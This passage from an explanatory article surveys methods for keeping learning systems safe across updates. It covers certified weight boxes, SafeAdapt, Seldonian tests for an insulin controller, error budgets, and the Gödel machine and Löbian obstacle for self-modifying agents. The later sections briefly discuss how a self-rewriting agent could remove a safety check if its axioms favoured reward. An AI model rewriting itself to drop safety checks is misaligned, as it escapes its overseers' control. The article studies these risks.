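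The remedy is to fit the box on one set of cases, freeze it, and certify it on another. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) also uses an independent sample for this kind of certificate. Keeping several boxes to choose from later requires a larger margin. In most of their text experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran the search for up to 700 steps and saved a box every 20 steps, for up to 35 boxes. For all 35 certificates to hold together with 95 percent confidence, the margin for 1,000 cases must rise from 3.9 to 5.7 percentage points.

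### Why early layers freeze

Interval bounds become looser as they pass through more layers. Suppose a unit in the first layer outputs h. Two units in the second layer each copy h, and the network's output is three times the first copy minus twice the second, so it always equals h. If changing a first-layer weight can move h between 1.9 and 2.1, the output also stays between 1.9 and 2.1. Interval bound propagation treats the two copies as independent, so it combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other and gets a range of 1.5 to 2.5, five times too wide.

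Varying a weight in the last layer doesn't cause this problem. If the multiplier on the first copy varies between 2.9 and 3.1 and everything else stays fixed, the calculated range of 1.8 to 2.2 is exact.

Changes to early-layer weights therefore use up far more of the permitted error than changes to late-layer weights, so the search gives early weights very narrow ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep network the early layers can become effectively frozen. The network can then recombine the features it already detects but can hardly learn to detect new ones.

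Tighter bounds would help. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that carries linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, which preserves some of the relationships between units. But the method uses a weight's sign to choose between an upper and a lower formula, so it cannot choose when the weight's range includes both positive and negative values.

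### Why the largest box is not the most useful

The size of a box is a poor guide to what a network can learn inside it. In the two-weight example, the largest box lets w₂ move by about 0.17, so the network couldn't learn a next task that requires w₂ to rise by 0.24. A box with less than a tenth of the area, which lets w₂ move by 0.24 and w₁ by only 0.02, would allow that change and keep all four old answers.

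Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw this in practice. Their search was still finding larger boxes after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for the next task had appeared early. The later boxes seemed to be larger because the search had widened the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task could still barely change. They therefore stop the search early and save boxes along the way.

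The researchers also tried freezing some weights, which makes the box smaller but leaves more room for the other weights. A network first learned two digits, then learned two more inside a certified box. With an ordinary box, its accuracy on the second task was only 20 percent. The researchers then used a small sample of data from the second task to estimate which weights the network would need. Freezing the other 82.5 percent raised accuracy to 73 percent, though freezing 95 percent lowered it to 7 percent or less. Without data from the second task, the best average was 39 percent. Results varied widely between the 15 runs. The method seems better suited to a planned update, where the developer knows roughly what the network will learn next, than to open-ended learning in the field.

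### Tests on images and text

The main image test divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, each with one odd and one even digit. A small network with two convolutional layers learned the pairs one after another, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. They used three versions of the task:

- In the easiest, the network knows which pair a digit belongs to and only has to choose between the two.
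- In the second, it has to say whether any digit is odd or even.
- In the hardest, it has to name the digit from all those it has learned so far.

All the continual-learning methods handled the easiest version. In the other two, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, and the certified boxes did about as well as methods without guarantees. In the odd-or-even version, the boxes preserved more accuracy on the first pair. Storing data made a large difference, and with 15,000 old examples the certified boxes beat A-GEM, an established method that also stores examples, on the hardest version.

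The researchers then used colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and a larger network, ResNet18. They trained the whole network on the first task but only the final classifier on later ones, so the certified box covers only the classifier. The method was consistently more accurate than its rivals at telling animals from vehicles. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the rivals achieved, as expected, because the guarantee describes the worst network in the box. Naming all ten kinds of object remained extremely difficult for every method.

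The text experiments used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The researchers took embeddings from five models, including ones from OpenAI and Alibaba, and trained a linear layer on them to detect hate speech in Jigsaw, a set of online comments. They computed a box of weights that guaranteed a minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, with the hateful and harmless classes counted equally. They then trained the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets while keeping its weights inside the box. A second experiment classified the sentiment of Twitter posts, first in English and then in other languages.

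In both experiments, the certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the old task. Accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower than the baseline without a box and sometimes matched or beat it. The hate-speech baseline used only one of the five embedding models, so a classifier using another could beat it simply because its embeddings were better. This makes it hard to judge how much the box reduces accuracy.

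In these tests, the researchers trained only a linear layer on frozen embeddings. The certificate covers how many comments that layer labels correctly, not what a language model writes or how a chatbot behaves. It would no longer hold if someone retrained the language model, because the embeddings would change. Using a single layer also avoids the loose bounds found in deep networks, so success here is little evidence that the method would work on all the weights of a language model.

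Statistical tests can already cover some updates to language models. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) applies one such test to models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the developer declares which questions the update should affect. The test then measures how often the old and new models choose different answers to all other questions.

After training a model to keep its old answers outside the declared area, the researchers needed a few hundred to a few thousand multiple-choice questions to certify that at most 5 percent of those answers had changed. No update passed on open-ended chat, where processing requests in different batches, without changing the model, changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of responses. Each certificate also covers only one finished update, whereas a certified box covers updates that nobody has proposed yet.

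### Safe actions in SafeAdapt

*SafeAdapt*, by Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, applies certified boxes to a policy, here a neural network that chooses an agent's next action. Changing a policy's weights, unlike changing a classifier's, may lead the agent to visit different places, so a sample of situations from the old policy may not represent those the agent will encounter under the new one.

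Anisimov and colleagues list every state in which at least one action is unsafe, so they don't need to sample. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a hazard. In their main test, a simulated game called Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. If the agent is next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe. A program can apply this rule to every square, and because the list is complete, the guarantee needs no margin for sampling error.

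The policy assigns a probability to each action, and after deployment the agent always takes the most probable one. The search for a box needs a smooth measure of safety, so Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability of the safe actions. A higher total does not always mean a safer policy. Suppose two of three actions are safe. If their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15, the total is 0.60 and the agent acts safely, since the unsafe action has probability 0.40. If they are 0.38 and 0.23, the total rises to 0.61, but the agent takes the unsafe action, which has probability 0.39.

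The total does guarantee safety once it exceeds M/(1 + M), where M is the number of safe actions. The safe actions then have an average probability above 1/(1 + M), so at least one of them is above that value. The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(1 + M), so none of them can be the most probable. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. This check is sound but not complete, since it rejects the safe policy with a total of 0.60. For a list of states, the method uses the largest M among them.

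The main theorem concerns a box in which interval bounds keep the total above the threshold in every listed state. Every policy in such a box takes a safe action in all of those states. Training clips the weights after each step, so the result holds for every version along the way. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, so the list can be complete.
- Every listed state has at least one safe action.
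- The original policy already exceeds the threshold in every listed state.
- The agent always takes its most probable action.

The last assumption excludes random exploration. An agent that samples actions from its policy will sometimes pick an unsafe one, even if the policy's weights are inside the certified range.

### What the Frozen Lake results cover

Anisimov and colleagues trained a policy on a four-by-four version of Frozen Lake, moved the holes, and let it learn the new layout. They repeated this with ten random seeds and compared SafeAdapt with elastic weight consolidation and with unconstrained training. The table gives the averages.

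| Method | Old task: listed states with a safe action | Old task: safe trajectories | Old task: reward | New task: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No constraint | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After the agent learned the new layout without constraints, it avoided the old layout's holes in one run out of ten and never reached the old goal. With elastic weight consolidation, it avoided the holes in six runs and reached the goal in three. With SafeAdapt, it avoided them in all ten and reached the goal in nine. The unconstrained policies still chose a safe action in 88 percent of the listed states on average, but a single unsafe action on the agent's path was enough for it to fall in. The researchers list only one setting for the strength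 of the elastic penalty, so a stronger penalty might have kept more runs safe.

The opposite happened in a second game, Poisoned Apple. All the methods produced safe trajectories on the old task, but agents from the two methods without guarantees chose unsafe actions in 7 percent of the listed states. The agents never reached those states in the test, so only watching them play would not have revealed the errors. These errors could matter if an agent started from a different square.

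On an eight-by-eight Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt stayed completely safe on the old task, but its success rate on the new one fell to 0.88, while the two competing methods stayed at 1.00. The larger grid has more states to protect, and the researchers kept the network the same size.

The guarantee covers only the old task. The holes move in the new layout, but the list of unsafe actions still describes the old holes. The agent can fall into the new holes any number of times while it learns, and the theorem does not rule out a final policy that still falls into them. In Frozen Lake, the policy's input also includes a label for the current task, so the agent can behave differently in each task. The certificate applies only when the input contains the old task's label.

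This is a serious limit for an agent that keeps learning to adapt to changed surroundings. If the old holes are gone, the certificate covers hazards that no longer exist. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends reassessing old safety labels against a robot's current dynamics and sensors. The developer could write a new list and compute a second box, but the theorem requires a policy that already handles the new hazards safely. Until the agent has learned one, it needs other protection, such as a runtime guard.

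### Repairing certificates during training

A developer can also let the weights move freely and repair the certificate when it breaks. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, start from a proof that records the range of every unit for the inputs that the property covers. Their method then works in four stages:

1. It samples a few inputs that the property covers, labels them with the old network's answers, and adds them to the new training data.
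2. During training, it penalises units whose values leave their recorded ranges.
3. After training, it checks whether the old proof still holds, and if not, tries to verify the property again.
4. If that fails, it adjusts individual units to restore the proof.

The adjustment usually changes a unit's bias, the constant it adds to its weighted inputs. Suppose the proof requires the unit's value to stay between 0 and 10, and the weighted inputs range from −1 to 6. Any bias from 1 to 4 satisfies this. If training has raised the bias to 5, the value can reach 11, so the method resets the bias to the midpoint, 2.5. When no bias works, the method searches for a wider range that still allows the property to be proved.

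Pham and Sun tried this on 42 ACAS Xu networks that satisfied the third collision-avoidance property. After ordinary retraining on other situations, 37 still satisfied it, and with the new method all 42 did. They also trained an image classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and proved that its answers for 25 images would stay the same if the pixels changed slightly. Ordinary retraining on the digits 5 to 9 broke all 25 proofs, whereas the new method preserved them. The sampled inputs alone were enough to preserve the property in 41 of the 42 ACAS Xu networks and all 25 image proofs. Only one network needed the final repair, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2 to 85.2 percent.

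This approach gives the learner more freedom than a box, because the weights can end up anywhere the final check approves. But the developer has no guarantee before training that the check will succeed. If the method cannot repair a certificate, it drops the certificate, and the developer has to reject the update or do without the property. The weights can also pass through unsafe values during training, so an agent could not safely act on them until the check was complete.

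A longer test shows that a preserved certificate may protect very little. Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, proved the same kind of property for 25 images, and then retrained it four times, adding two digits each time. All 25 certificates still held. At the end, the network recognised 64 percent of 0s, 78 percent of 1s and over 95 percent of 8s and 9s, but none of the digits from 2 to 7. No certificate covered those digits, and the last round of training did not include them.

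## An insulin controller that must pass a statistical test before each update

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues use a statistical test to decide whether to update an insulin controller. Their algorithm learns from a patient's own records and changes the treatment only when the test gives high confidence that low blood sugar will not become worse. *SafeAdapt* works on a grid small enough to list every unsafe move, but nobody can write such a list for insulin, because a dose that suits a patient on one day can be dangerous on another. They tested the algorithm on simulated patients and caution that it is a proof of principle, not a treatment.

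### What the controller sets

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Many inject a dose before each meal, and a program called a bolus calculator works out how much:

dose = carbohydrate in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how far one unit lowers blood sugar. The target blood sugar is 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Suppose a patient with a blood sugar of 168 mg/dL is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CR at 10 and CF at 12, the dose is 6 + 5 = 11 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 12.1 units.

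The right values differ from person to person, so a physician has to start with a guess. In the main experiment, the physician allows CR to vary from 8.5 to 11 and CF from 10 to 15, and the calculator picks a random pair from these ranges each day. The algorithm then looks for a smaller range that works better. A policy is therefore a range of settings, and an update replaces one range with another.

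The day's harm is the average of a score given to each minute. A minute scores (108 − g)²/1623 when blood sugar g is below 108, and zero otherwise. A reading of 70, a common threshold for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), scores 0.89, and a reading of 50 scores 2.07. The main objective also penalises high blood sugar, but only half as heavily for the same distance from the target.

The user of the algorithm, such as a diabetes specialist, chooses the objective, the harm measure and a limit δ on the probability of error, here 5 percent. The designer has to build an algorithm that satisfies

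Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and the function g is the average harm under that policy minus the average harm under the old one. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet such a requirement Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character created by Isaac Asimov. In an announcement by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Thomas puts the instruction to the controller in plain words: "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia."

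The 5 percent is a probability over the data that happen to be collected. If many identical patients each supplied their own records, at most 5 percent of them would receive a policy more harmful than their old one. The requirement compares averages, so a policy that meets it can still cause a dangerous episode. The comparison is also only with the old policy, so if that was poor, the new one may be equally poor.

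### Choosing a candidate and testing it

The general algorithm has four steps:

1. It splits the records into two parts.
2. Using the first part, it chooses one candidate that should score well on the objective and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Using the second part, it calculates a high-confidence upper bound on g for that candidate.
4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

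As with certified boxes, the split guards against a candidate that looks good only on the records used to choose it.

In the diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues had only 27 candidates, each covering a quarter of the physician's range, so they tested all of them on all the records instead of splitting the data. This required 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the old policy. Giving each bound an error probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, makes all 28 hold together with 95 percent confidence. The algorithm then picks the candidate with the best predicted score among those that pass.

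The bounds come from Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a normal distribution. This is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "quasi-Seldonian". Avoiding the assumption can require far more data. In a separate test, where the task was to predict job applicants' aptitude while limiting discrimination, the quasi-Seldonian version needed about 10,000 records before it returned a solution more often than not, and the version without the assumption needed about 300,000.

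### Judging a new policy from old data

Before any patient uses a new policy, the test has to estimate how much harm it would cause. Importance sampling does this by reweighting days recorded under the old policy. Each day's weight is the probability of its settings under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one.

Suppose the old policy chooses setting A on 80 percent of days and setting B on 20 percent, and the new policy would choose each half the time. In ten days of records, each of the eight days with A has a harm of 1, and each of the two days with B has a harm of 3.

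| Setting | Days | Harm per day | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 15 |

The old policy's average harm is 14/10 = 1.4, and the estimate for the new policy is 20/10 = 2. The test should therefore reject the new policy, and no patient has had to try it.

Two of the ten days account for three quarters of that estimate. If one of them had a harm of 5 instead of 3, the estimate would rise to 2.5. This sensitivity to a few records grows when a policy makes a sequence of decisions, because the weights multiply. Ten decisions with a weight of 2.5 each give a single record a weight of about 9,500. Thomas and colleagues avoid multiplying weights by treating the choice of CR and CF as one decision per day.

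Importance sampling is especially simple in this experiment because each candidate draws its settings evenly from a quarter of the old range. The researchers average the days whose settings fell inside that quarter, about 19 of the 75 recorded days for each candidate. To reduce the noise, they also use predictions from a model of a similar patient. The settings that look best in that model would often have caused hypoglycaemia in the simulated patient being treated, but for this purpose the model only has to predict how one day differs from another.

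Importance sampling can't evaluate settings that the old policy never tried. The physician's range therefore has to include some variety, and in this experiment it included CR values near 8.5 that cause frequent hypoglycaemia. The guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, so it doesn't protect the patient from the old policy while the records accumulate.

### Results in simulated patients

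Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of diabetes treatments. They ran the algorithm 200 times for one simulated adult, with random meals each time. The baseline was the same algorithm without the safety test, so it always adopted the candidate with the best predicted score.

With little data, the baseline often chose policies that made low blood sugar worse, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The algorithm with the statistical test did not do this in any trial. It sometimes found a new policy after one month of data and always did after five.

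The safety test added little delay here. The baseline needed about 75 days of data before 95 percent of its choices were safe, and the algorithm with the test began to return solutions frequently at about the same point. A physician treating a real patient would not know when that point had arrived, but the test determines this from the patient's own records.

The new policies increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, they confirmed that every candidate would either violate the constraint or lower the main score. The algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. Across ten simulated adults and four definitions of harm, its error rate stayed well below 5 percent.

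The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial for software that implements these algorithms, repeats the experiment with a different simulator and patient. This version does split the data in half. The algorithm found its first solutions after about 15 days but needed about 1,000 days to find one every time. None of its solutions violated the constraint, while the baseline produced violations with up to 100 days of data.

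The tutorial also set the limit on harm using 5,000 simulated days under the old policy, an advantage no clinic would have. In its first attempt, the new range could have any size, and the algorithm shrank it until it contained only a few recorded days. The estimate looked excellent but was based on too few days to mean much. The developers fixed this by requiring every candidate to cover a third of the original range.

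### Other uses of the test

The method grew out of high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and two colleagues introduced in 2015 and applied to online advertising. That version required only that, with high probability, the new policy's expected performance not fall below a chosen baseline. The 2019 version lets the user constrain other outcomes, such as hypoglycaemia.

Researchers continue to refine the original form. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes an algorithm that splits the data, tests a candidate against the baseline and keeps the baseline if the candidate fails. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its rate of false approvals was at most 5 percent. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) addresses the multiplying weights. It calculates one bound by exact importance sampling and another from a truncated formula, with an allowance for truncation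 error, and uses the higher one.

Others apply such tests to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) runs a separate safety test on a fine-tuned model after selecting it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies systems that generate N answers and keep the best one. Its method uses an N above 1 only when a lower bound on the improvement is positive, but the guarantee is asymptotic, so it may not hold exactly for a finite amount of data.

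### Limiting expected cost during training

Constrained policy optimisation also separates safety from performance, but it has no test that an update must pass before use. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the agent a reward to maximise and a cost whose expected discounted total must stay below a limit d. In that total, a cost t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

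At each update, the algorithm uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of nearby policies. It then takes the best step whose predicted cost stays within the limit. The prediction assumes that the agent will keep visiting the same situations, which becomes less accurate as the policy changes, so the algorithm also limits the size of each step. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy is at most

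d + √(2s) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where s is the limit on the step's size and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action can cause in any situation.

This bound can be too loose to be useful. For γ = 0.99, s = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140, but if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100. The practical algorithm adds approximations and estimates everything from samples, so it can make a bad update. If no nearby policy then appears to meet the limit, the next update only tries to reduce the cost.

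The method still worked well in simulation. Achiam and colleagues trained robots to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, and to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The safety cost stayed close to the limit in every task. Simple penalties were much harder to tune. With a penalty weight of 1, a four-legged robot incurred huge safety costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

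The algorithm discovers each violation only by running the new policy. A robot in a simulator can exceed the limit for a few updates and recover, but a diabetic patient could fall into a coma. *Deep SPI* (2025) follows the same general approach but limits each step by restricting the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, which importance sampling uses as a weight. It proves that repeated updates improve the policy when there are finitely many states and actions.

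### Sharing one error budget among many updates

A 5 percent risk per update can become a large risk over time. Suppose a controller proposes twenty unsafe updates, and each independent test has a 5 percent chance of approving an unsafe one. The chance that the tests reject all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one unsafe update is approved is 64 percent. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that running their algorithm k times can raise the risk to as much as kδ, where δ is the risk limit for a single run, and they leave a version for repeated use to future work.

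An error budget solves this by making later tests stricter. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such budgets for programs that modify themselves. One schedule allows test k an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), where δ is the total budget. If δ is 5 percent, the first test gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the twentieth 0.012 percent. The first twenty add up to 4.76 percent, and the total never exceeds 5 percent however many tests follow.

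The proof uses only the fact that the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The tests do not have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. Failed tests also count against the error budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count, because otherwise a developer could retry a bad update until it passed.

Stricter tests need more data. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a test that compares two versions on the same n cases, with each difference in score between −1 and 1. If the new version is better by μ on average, the test approves it with probability at least 1 − β when

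n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where α is the error probability allowed for that test. The table shows the result for an improvement of 0.1 and a 90 percent chance of approval. A single test at 5 percent would need 2,111 cases.

| Test number | Allowed error | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,365 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 3,276 |
| 20 | 0.012% | 4,093 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 5,026 |

The number of cases required less than doubles by the twentieth test. A developer who knows in advance that there will be exactly twenty tests can allot 0.25 percent to each, which takes 3,145 cases per test. The size of the improvement matters more, because halving it to 0.05 quadruples the number of cases. Improvements usually get smaller as a system approaches its best performance.

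If the developer cannot collect more data, the tests reject more good updates. With 2,111 cases, the formula guarantees a 90 percent chance of approving the improvement at an allowed error of 5 percent. By the twentieth test, the guaranteed chance falls to about 6 percent. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and others had already identified this loss of approvals in a 2021 study of self-updating medical prediction models.

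For a single patient, twenty tests would also take more than eight years at five months of records per test, even without the extra data that stricter tests require. Pooling records from many patients would make frequent updates more realistic, but the guarantee would then apply to the average patient, and Thomas and colleagues wanted one for each individual.

### Small losses that each test permits

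An error budget limits the test's mistakes, but it does not prevent small losses that the test correctly allows. The insulin constraint permits no increase in average harm, but some definitions of safe policy improvement allow some increase. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), a new policy may perform worse than the old one by up to a chosen amount ζ. One method the paper discusses departs from the old policy only where it has enough data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar definition and adds a shield that restricts the available actions.

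If each update is allowed to lose 2 points and developers compare it only with the version before, twenty updates can lose 40 points without failing a test. Hamm and Zhang (2026) prevent this in *TAME* by comparing every version with the starting one. If the estimates are accurate to within 1 point, no version can be more than 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 points below the start, regardless of the number of updates. Developers can also use the best level reached so far as the reference, which preserves later gains too.

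Hamm and Zhang tested this on a language model that edited its own prompts for several kinds of task. Without a fixed reference, performance on at least one kind of task dropped badly at some point in 13 of 30 runs, even as the average rose. The drops were not visible in the final prompts. With either reference, this happened in none of the 30 runs. The stricter comparison also rejects some updates that would have raised the average.

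### When the patient or the surroundings change

The main objection to all these tests is that they assume the future will resemble the data. Importance sampling corrects for a change of policy, but not for a change in the patient. Someone who recovers from an illness or takes up running may respond differently to every dose. The old records would then be misleading, and having more of them would only increase confidence in a wrong estimate. Thomas and colleagues did not simulate physical activity, and they recommend adding it before any clinical use.

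They suggest bounds that tolerate a limited difference between past and future data, but leave open whether such bounds would work. The test could instead use only recent records. This removes outdated days but leaves less data, so the controller will keep its old policy more often. That policy may no longer be safe, and "No Solution Found" means only that the algorithm has too little evidence for a change.

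Updating a policy can itself change how the surroundings behave. For example, pedestrians may walk differently around a robot that keeps a greater distance. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) therefore collects new runs after each update and recalculates a safety margin. The new margin equals the measured prediction error plus κ times the change in the margin, where κ is an upper bound on how strongly the surroundings react to a change in policy.

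Suppose the margin is 2 metres and κ is 0.5. If fresh runs give an error of 1.4 metres, the margin shrinks only to 1.6 metres, because the new policy may change how people move. If the error is 2.3 metres, the margin grows to 2.6 metres. The error here is a level that only a small share of runs exceed, corrected for sample size. To keep that share below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, the method needs at least 150 runs after every update.

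This works only if the designers know a valid limit on the reaction. κ does not account for changes that the controller's last update didn't cause, such as a patient's illness. A deployed insulin controller would need to keep measuring low blood sugar after an update passes, and stop using the policy if harm rises. Learning also can't move CR and CF outside the physician's range, but that range protects the patient only if every setting inside it is tolerable, and in the experiment some were not.

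## Agents that must approve their own successors

The insulin controller can change its doses but not the test that approves the changes. An agent that can rewrite its entire program could also rewrite its rule for approving changes, so one bad decision could corrupt all later ones. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that such an agent should rewrite itself only after proving that the new version is better.

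### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. The machine has a utility function, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life. One part of its initial program acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the initial program. The axioms can describe the program that contains them without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

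The machine changes itself in four steps:

1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite.
2. It tries to prove that running the candidate at a certain time t gives higher expected utility than not running it.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine checks that t has not already passed.
4. At time t, it runs the candidate, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

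If a Gödel machine does not run a candidate rewrite, it keeps searching and may find a better one. The utility of waiting includes that possibility, so a rewrite must have higher expected utility than continuing the search. For example, a rewrite that slightly improved the machine's behaviour but deleted the proof searcher could fail this comparison. Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, but they are optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial search method. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, the machine can accept a harmful rewrite on the basis of a valid proof.

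The proof also concerns utility, which may not include safety. If the axioms imply that removing a safety check would raise the total reward, the machine will remove the check. Designers could require a proof that each rewrite preserves a safety property, but the machine would still have to find that proof.

### Why the proofs are hard to find

The machine can easily prove that some changes are worthwhile. For example, if it can double the speed of part of its proof searcher in a negligible share of its lifetime, it does not need to calculate the exact utility of making or not making the change. Learning rarely produces such simple cases. When training adjusts thousands of weights in a neural network, a proof of higher reward has to establish how the new network will respond to future inputs and how the environment will react. Wu and colleagues point out that the axioms can include probabilities,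 so uncertainty does not rule out a proof. In practice, it is difficult to model a complex learning system adequately and then prove something useful about it.

The search can also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, giving each a share of the computing time that shrinks exponentially with its length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 10⁻²⁰. Even if it needed only 20 steps to produce its proof, the search could take around 2 × 10²¹ steps, or tens of thousands of years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber calls the method asymptotically optimal despite this slowdown because the slowdown factor does not grow with the difficulty of the proof.

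Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore some real improvements because it could not prove that they help. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much either when no proof exists. However, engineers often adopt changes based on experimental evidence, without a proof.

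### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

Another difficulty arises when the new version will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent design "tiles" if each version is willing to create or keep a successor with the same design, like a repeating pattern on a floor.

Suppose an agent controls the valve from the first section. It takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the output will stay at or below 1. It now wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The successor will find proofs that the agent has not found, so the agent cannot check each future action in advance. It needs a general argument:

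1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Everything that T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish the first statement by examining the successor's code. But to approve the successor under its own rule, it must also prove the second statement inside T. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out, even though the second statement seems harmless for an agent that already acts on T's proofs.

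Let Prov(φ) mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem holds for any system T that contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs:

If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove that it is reliable about a statement only if it can prove the statement. If it could do this for all statements, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ is true". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that T proves Prov(φ) → φ. The argument then goes as follows:

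1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves Prov(ψ) → φ, because ψ is equivalent to that statement.
2. If T proves ψ, then T also proves Prov(ψ), because it can check its own proof.
3. Together, these give a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ).
4. Combining this with the assumption, T proves Prov(ψ) → φ.
5. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. T therefore proves Prov(ψ), and step 4 then gives φ.

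For the valve, φ could be "if the successor takes action b, the output stays at or below 1". The agent can trust a future proof of this statement only if it could already prove the statement itself. The general argument would have to cover every action, so T would have to prove the statement for each one in advance. The agent can still approve a successor whose possible actions it can check directly, but not one it has to trust because the successor will know more than the agent does.

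This obstacle affects only some kinds of self-modification. A proof that a network's output stays below 1 for a certain set of weights does not depend on T's reliability about future proofs, because the network does not act on proofs. A Gödel machine can face the obstacle when a rewrite's benefit depends on later versions making good choices from the same axioms. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms. The machine may still be able to compare two versions that rely equally on the axioms, as when it speeds up its proof searcher.

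### Escapes and their costs

One way around this problem is to give each successor a weaker formal system than its parent's. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀. Similarly, an agent that uses T₂ can approve one that uses T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a chain of ten successors, but each can prove less than the one before, and the last cannot approve another in this way.

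Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a scheme in which every generation keeps the same system but proves only that its goal will hold for a finite, unspecified number of further steps. The agent therefore has no proof that its goal will hold indefinitely.

Too much trust causes a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it may leave the job to the successor. If the successor and every later version reason the same way, the button never gets pressed.

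Restricting the environment can also help. Soares and Benja Fallenstein showed that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic properties of their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) builds on this work by showing that causal graphs (diagrams of which variables influence which others) have those properties if they have a specific structure. The guarantee does not extend to agents in other environments.

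In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues later developed logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computing time. The method treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

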